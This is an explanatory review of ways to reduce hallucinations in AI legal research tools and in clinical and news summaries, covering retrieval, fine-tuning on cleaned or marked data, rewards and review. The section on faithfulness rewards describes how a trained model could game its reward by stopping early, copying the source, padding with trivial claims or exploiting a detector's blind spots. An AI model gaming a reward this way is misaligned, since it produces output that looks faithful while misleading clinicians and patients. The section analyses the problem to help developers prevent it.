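Legal publishers sell research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, and LexisNexis has advertised its tool's linked citations as "hallucination-free". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three such tools on 202 questions between March and May 2024. The questions covered general law, differences between courts, recent changes in the law and facts about cases, and some rested on a false premise.

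The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim that the source did not support. They called a response incomplete if the tool did not answer the question or answered correctly without citing a source. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete responses |
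|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | about half |

Ask Practical Law AI had about the same overall hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but it achieved that rate by seldom giving a complete answer. Its answers were probably incomplete because it searches only articles by the publisher's own lawyers, not cases and statutes.

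Answer length explains part of the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, but not all of it. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw's had more chances to contain an error. If errors were independent and evenly spread, about 15% of 100-word passages in Westlaw's complete answers would contain one, compared with about 10% in Lexis+ AI's.

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. That comparison may overstate the benefit of retrieval, because the prompt instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discouraged it from abstaining. Direct answers from Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

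Many of the errors came from misreading a real case. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court held. In another answer, it attributed a defendant's position to the court. Lexis+ AI presented an older California decision as valid law and cited the case that had overturned it. Even after retrieving the right document, a model can confuse a court's ruling with an argument the court rejected.

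Retrieval can also fail at the search stage. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, it returned a real case decided by another judge.

The company Vals AI later tested different products. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), three legal research tools and ChatGPT each answered 79% to 81% of 210 questions accurately, compared with 71% for lawyers. The legal tools averaged 76% for citing suitable authorities, and ChatGPT scored 70%. Access to legal databases therefore seems to have improved the citations more than the accuracy of the answers. Scores averaged 11 points lower on questions that covered the law of several states.

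Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that the test had 200 questions and that Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, without follow-up questions. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, did not take part, so the test can't show whether their tools have improved. It also measured accuracy rather than hallucination, and an answer may be inaccurate because it left something out.

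### Medical databases as a guide

Williams tested whether retrieval also helps a model that already has a source. The models had the record of a clinical trial, and the software added ten related abstracts from PubMed. It chose them from 13,746 candidates by how close they were in meaning to the trial's title and summary, and raised the scores of abstracts that shared a drug or disease with the trial according to a *knowledge graph*, a database that links papers to the things they mention. The models were prompted to use the abstracts as background and to add nothing from them to the summary they wrote.

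An entailment classifier estimated the probability that each sentence followed from the trial record. With the extra abstracts, the average probability rose by 0.0125, and the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5 rose by 0.0130. Both gains were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but with 1,800 pairs of summaries even a tiny difference can be significant. For nine-sentence summaries, the second gain is about one more supported sentence in every eight or nine summaries.

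Even that may overstate the benefit, because the classifier was poor at detecting unsupported claims and nobody annotated the new summaries. Williams also did not test retrieval without the knowledge graph, so the graph's share of the gain is unknown. The graph had no entries for 43% of the abstracts, and searches for two widely used cancer drugs, pembrolizumab and bevacizumab, found nothing. Extra abstracts also give the model more facts from outside the trial record that it could wrongly include.

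Other methods steer the model's choice of words as it writes. Context-aware decoding favours words that the source makes more probable. *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries* (Mehenni, 2025) uses a medical ontology, a structured map of concepts and the relations between them, to choose among possible continuations. If the model is reporting a patient's drugs, a continuation scores higher when it names something the ontology classes as a drug, and when it shares pairs of words with the patient's notes.

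Mehenni reports fewer hallucinations in summaries of hospital notes. But an ontology records that aspirin is a drug, not whether a particular patient took it. To avoid inventing prescriptions, the method has to rely mainly on the part of its score that measures overlap with the notes, which favours copying.

### Cleaner training examples

Further training can damage abilities that a model already has. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025), in *IKnow*, trained a small Llama chat model on 3,000 news articles by ordinary next-word prediction. Its score for answering questions about the articles, measured by overlap with reference answers, fell from 34.7 to 0.2. When they instead trained it on short request-and-reply exercises made from the same articles, such as filling in a missing phrase, the score rose to between 35.5 and 36.8. These exercises need no human labels. Training a small set of added weights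 while keeping the original ones fixed also avoided the collapse. Zhang and colleagues did not measure hallucination.

For summaries, it matters whether the training examples are faithful. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for their patients. Two senior medical students compared each summary with the part of the record that describes the hospital stay. They found 286 statements that this text did not support or that contradicted it. These statements may still be correct, because the doctors could see the rest of the record.

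The researchers then removed or replaced these statements. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 on the 100 original summaries and another on the 100 cleaned ones. They also gave GPT-4 five original summaries, five cleaned ones, or no examples. The medical students checked each model's summaries of 20 other hospital stays.

| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts | Words |
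|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, five original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

The length of Llama 2's summaries and the number of missing facts hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from including less information. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 20 summaries per model and they varied widely. The margin of error on the difference of 1.05 is about 1.4, though the margin could be smaller because both copies summarised the same records.

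Cleaning seems to have reduced only one kind of error. Across the 20 summaries, unsupported statements fell from 49 to 27, while contradictions went from 3 to 4. That makes sense if the doctors' summaries had taught the model to add details, since removing those details would not teach it to read the record more accurately.

With no examples in its prompt, GPT-4 made far fewer errors and left out fewer key facts than either version of Llama 2. A hospital should therefore compare any model it fine-tunes with a stronger general model given a plain prompt. GPT-4's results suggest that examples with unsupported statements can do harm even in a prompt, although the difference between 0.70 and 0.45 is only five errors in total.

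### Training against marked errors

A developer can train the model to avoid unfaithful words instead of removing unfaithful summaries from the training data. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four small open models summarise news articles and chat conversations. GPT-4o then marked any words inconsistent with the source. This produced 111,897 training summaries, some with marked errors and some without.

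The most stable of the three methods they compared was *unlikelihood training*, which uses a different loss for each kind of summary:

summary without errors: loss = −(1 − ε) Σ log p(x), summed over all tokens

summary with errors: loss = −ε Σ log(1 − p(x)), summed over the marked tokens only

Here p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to token x at that point in the text, and ε, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the marked errors. The first line is the ordinary training loss. The second gives a large loss when the model assigns a high probability to a marked token.

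Suppose a training summary ends "She went home the same day with aspirin", and GPT-4o has marked "aspirin" because the note doesn't mention it. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.6, the loss before weighting is −log(1 − 0.6), or 0.92. Lowering the probability to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.11. There is no penalty for "She went home the same day", which is correct.

A simpler method, *gradient ascent*, reverses the sign of the ordinary loss for marked tokens, giving log p(x). This has no lower limit (it is −2.3 at a probability of 0.1 and −6.9 at 0.001), so training can keep lowering it long after the model has stopped producing the token. Gradient ascent helped slightly when the weight ε was 0.01, but larger values eventually left the model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still worked with ε at 0.7.

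Neither loss determines what the model writes instead. The probability taken from "aspirin" could go to a full stop or to "ibuprofen", and the model has to learn which is right from the error-free summaries.

The third method trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts a fraction of the second copy's. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chat conversations. The first score is GPT-4o's rating out of 5 for consistency with the source, and the second comes from AlignScore, a separate trained detector.

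| Training | GPT-4o rating | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 4.58 | 0.900 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.64 | 0.918 |
| Unlikelihood | 4.75 | 0.918 |
| Subtracted weights | 4.76 | 0.928 |

Because GPT-4o both marked the errors and rated the results, a model could score higher by avoiding only the errors that GPT-4o notices. The rise in AlignScore makes it less likely that this explains the whole improvement. The gains are also small compared with the effect of model size. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on faithful summaries scored 4.04, and unlikelihood training raised that only to 4.17.

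The main results don't include the length of the summaries or how much of the source they covered, so some of the improvement could come from summaries that contain less information. Huang and colleagues did not test medical, legal or financial documents, where GPT-4o may mark errors less accurately.

### Rewards for faithfulness

Preference training and reinforcement learning usually use judgements of whole summaries instead of marked words. Preference training can teach a model to favour the more faithful of two summaries of the same document, and reinforcement learning can reward summaries that software scores as faithful. Huang and colleagues did not compare their methods with direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, so their results don't show which works better.

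An obvious reward is the FActScore formula with the source document as the reference. Like a hallucination rate, it can give a perfect score to a summary that says very little or copies everything. The note about the 71-year-old woman with chest pain contains about seven facts: her sex, her age, her arrival at the emergency department, the chest pain, the blood test result, her return home the same day and the clinic visit in two weeks. The table compares the flawed summary of that note with two ways of cheating. *Coverage* is the share of the seven facts that the summary includes.

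| Summary | Reward | Coverage | Reward × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary, with two errors | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0.51 |
| "A woman had chest pain" | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 0.29 |
| The note copied word for word | 7/7 = 1.00 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

Once every claim in a summary has support, adding another can't raise the reward and may lower it, so a model trained on this reward alone would learn to stop early. Multiplying the reward by coverage ranks the flawed but fuller summary above the very short one. Copying the source would still earn the full reward, so the developer would also need to limit length.

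Another option is to give one point for each supported claim and deduct points for each unsupported one, like the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for answers from memory. With a deduction of nine points, the model should include a claim only if it is more than 90% likely to be supported. This removes the incentive to stop early but encourages the model to pad the summary with safe, trivial claims.

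A model can meet a length limit by copying a few well-chosen sentences from the source. That may suit a doctor, but it would not suit a patient who needs plain language. A developer could limit the share of three-word sequences taken from the source, but this would also make the model more likely to reword doses and legal terms that it should leave unchanged.

Training can also teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. If the detector accepts stock phrases such as "in no acute distress", the model may learn to use them whether or not anyone examined the patient. An evaluation with the same detector would not reveal the problem, so the developer needs a different detector or human readers for the final test.

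### Teaching a model to leave details out

In a summary, the equivalent of "I don't know" is leaving out a detail that the source lacks or stating that the source doesn't give it. Telling a model to do this may not be enough, since the models that Williams told to acknowledge missing data still often added unsupported claims.

A developer could also teach this by example, using some training notes that give a dose and some that don't, with summaries that mention a dose only when the note does. The model needs both kinds, just as Kang and colleagues' models needed "I don't know" answers on the right questions to learn when to abstain. A model trained only on summaries without doses could learn to omit them everywhere, and one trained only on summaries with doses could learn to invent them, as the financial summariser did with cash flow figures.

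Hegselmann and colleagues came closest to testing this idea with their cleaned summaries, but they did not test separately whether the model had learned to recognise when a particular kind of detail was missing.

### Checking a summary after the model has written it

Software can check a finished summary claim by claim, and delete, rewrite or flag the claims that fail. This works with any model, but its value depends on how accurately the software detects errors. When Hegselmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 to mark hallucinations in the model-written patient summaries, it found about 22% of the errors that the medical students had marked, and only 13% of its flags were correct.

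Newer detectors can do much better, but their results on specialised text vary widely, as Pakull and colleagues found with German hospital letters. If software deletes every flagged sentence, it also removes correct information that was flagged by mistake. Asking a model to rewrite the summary avoids some of that loss, but it adds delay and cost to every summary and may introduce new errors.

Linking each claim in a summary to a source passage makes the summary easier to check, but doesn't show that it is right. Magesh and colleagues found links to real cases that did not support the claims beside them. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A lawyer can detect an invented case by searching for its name, but to detect an unsupported claim about a real case, the lawyer has to read the relevant part, compare it with the claim,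 and check that the case is still valid law.

Links should work better for a summary of one document, because the reader has only one text to search and doesn't need to judge its authority. Unsupported additions are still a problem. No passage in the source mentions the aspirin that appears in the hospital summary, so software that must provide a link for every sentence might link that one to the line about the woman going home.

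Expert review also misses errors. The two medical students who checked the model-written patient summaries agreed on a final list of 114 hallucinations, but only 59% of these were errors that both had found when working separately. If each student found about half of the rest, each missed roughly one error in five. That estimate may be too high, because some of the disagreement was probably about what counts as an error, or too low, because the list leaves out any errors that both students missed.

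The students reviewed the summaries under favourable conditions. They had practised with a written protocol, they were looking specifically for hallucinations, and no source text was longer than 4,000 characters. They still needed about 12 minutes for each model-written summary and 18 for each doctor-written one. A clinician who has to approve a summary between appointments would probably spend less time on it and miss more hallucinations.

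A reviewer's misses matter less when the model makes few errors. GPT-4 with no examples made 0.45 errors per summary, so a reviewer who caught 79% of them would leave about one error in every eleven summaries. The fine-tuned Llama 2 made 1.55 errors per summary even with cleaned examples, so the same reviewer would leave about one error in every three summaries.

### Costs and the errors each method addresses

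The methods differ in what they require and in which errors they are likely to reduce.

| Method | What it needs | Error it mainly addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | A few good summaries | Wrong style or format | Little evidence on faithfulness |
| Retrieval | A current, searchable collection | Facts invented for lack of a source | Model can misread what it finds |
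| Context-aware decoding | Access to token probabilities and two runs per token | Source facts replaced from memory | Can favour the wrong detail from the source |
| Cleaned training summaries | Expert annotation and fine-tuning | Unsupported additions | No fall in contradictions |
| Training against marked errors | Many marked summaries and fine-tuning | Errors that the marking model can spot | Untested on specialised text |
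| Faithfulness reward | A reliable detector and repeated generation during training | Whatever the detector measures | Copying and saying less |
| Automatic checking | A detector and extra computation per summary | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Missed errors and false alarms |
| Expert review | An expert's time for every summary | Any error, including omissions | Slow, and still misses errors |

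None of the training methods directly addresses misreading, such as when the model states the opposite of what a court held. Training on marked errors could help if enough of them are misreadings, but the annotator must understand the document well enough to find them. For contracts and court decisions, that probably means paying lawyers, at least to check a model's annotations.

Experts need to clean training data only once, but they have to review a model's output for as long as it is in use. The two students spent about 72 hours between them marking the 100 doctor-written summaries and settling their disagreements. In that time, one expert could review about 290 finished summaries at 15 minutes each. A busy hospital would soon produce more than that, so cleaning the data could take less expert time than reviewing every summary. But the model trained on the cleaned data still made more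 than one error per summary, so its output would need review as well.
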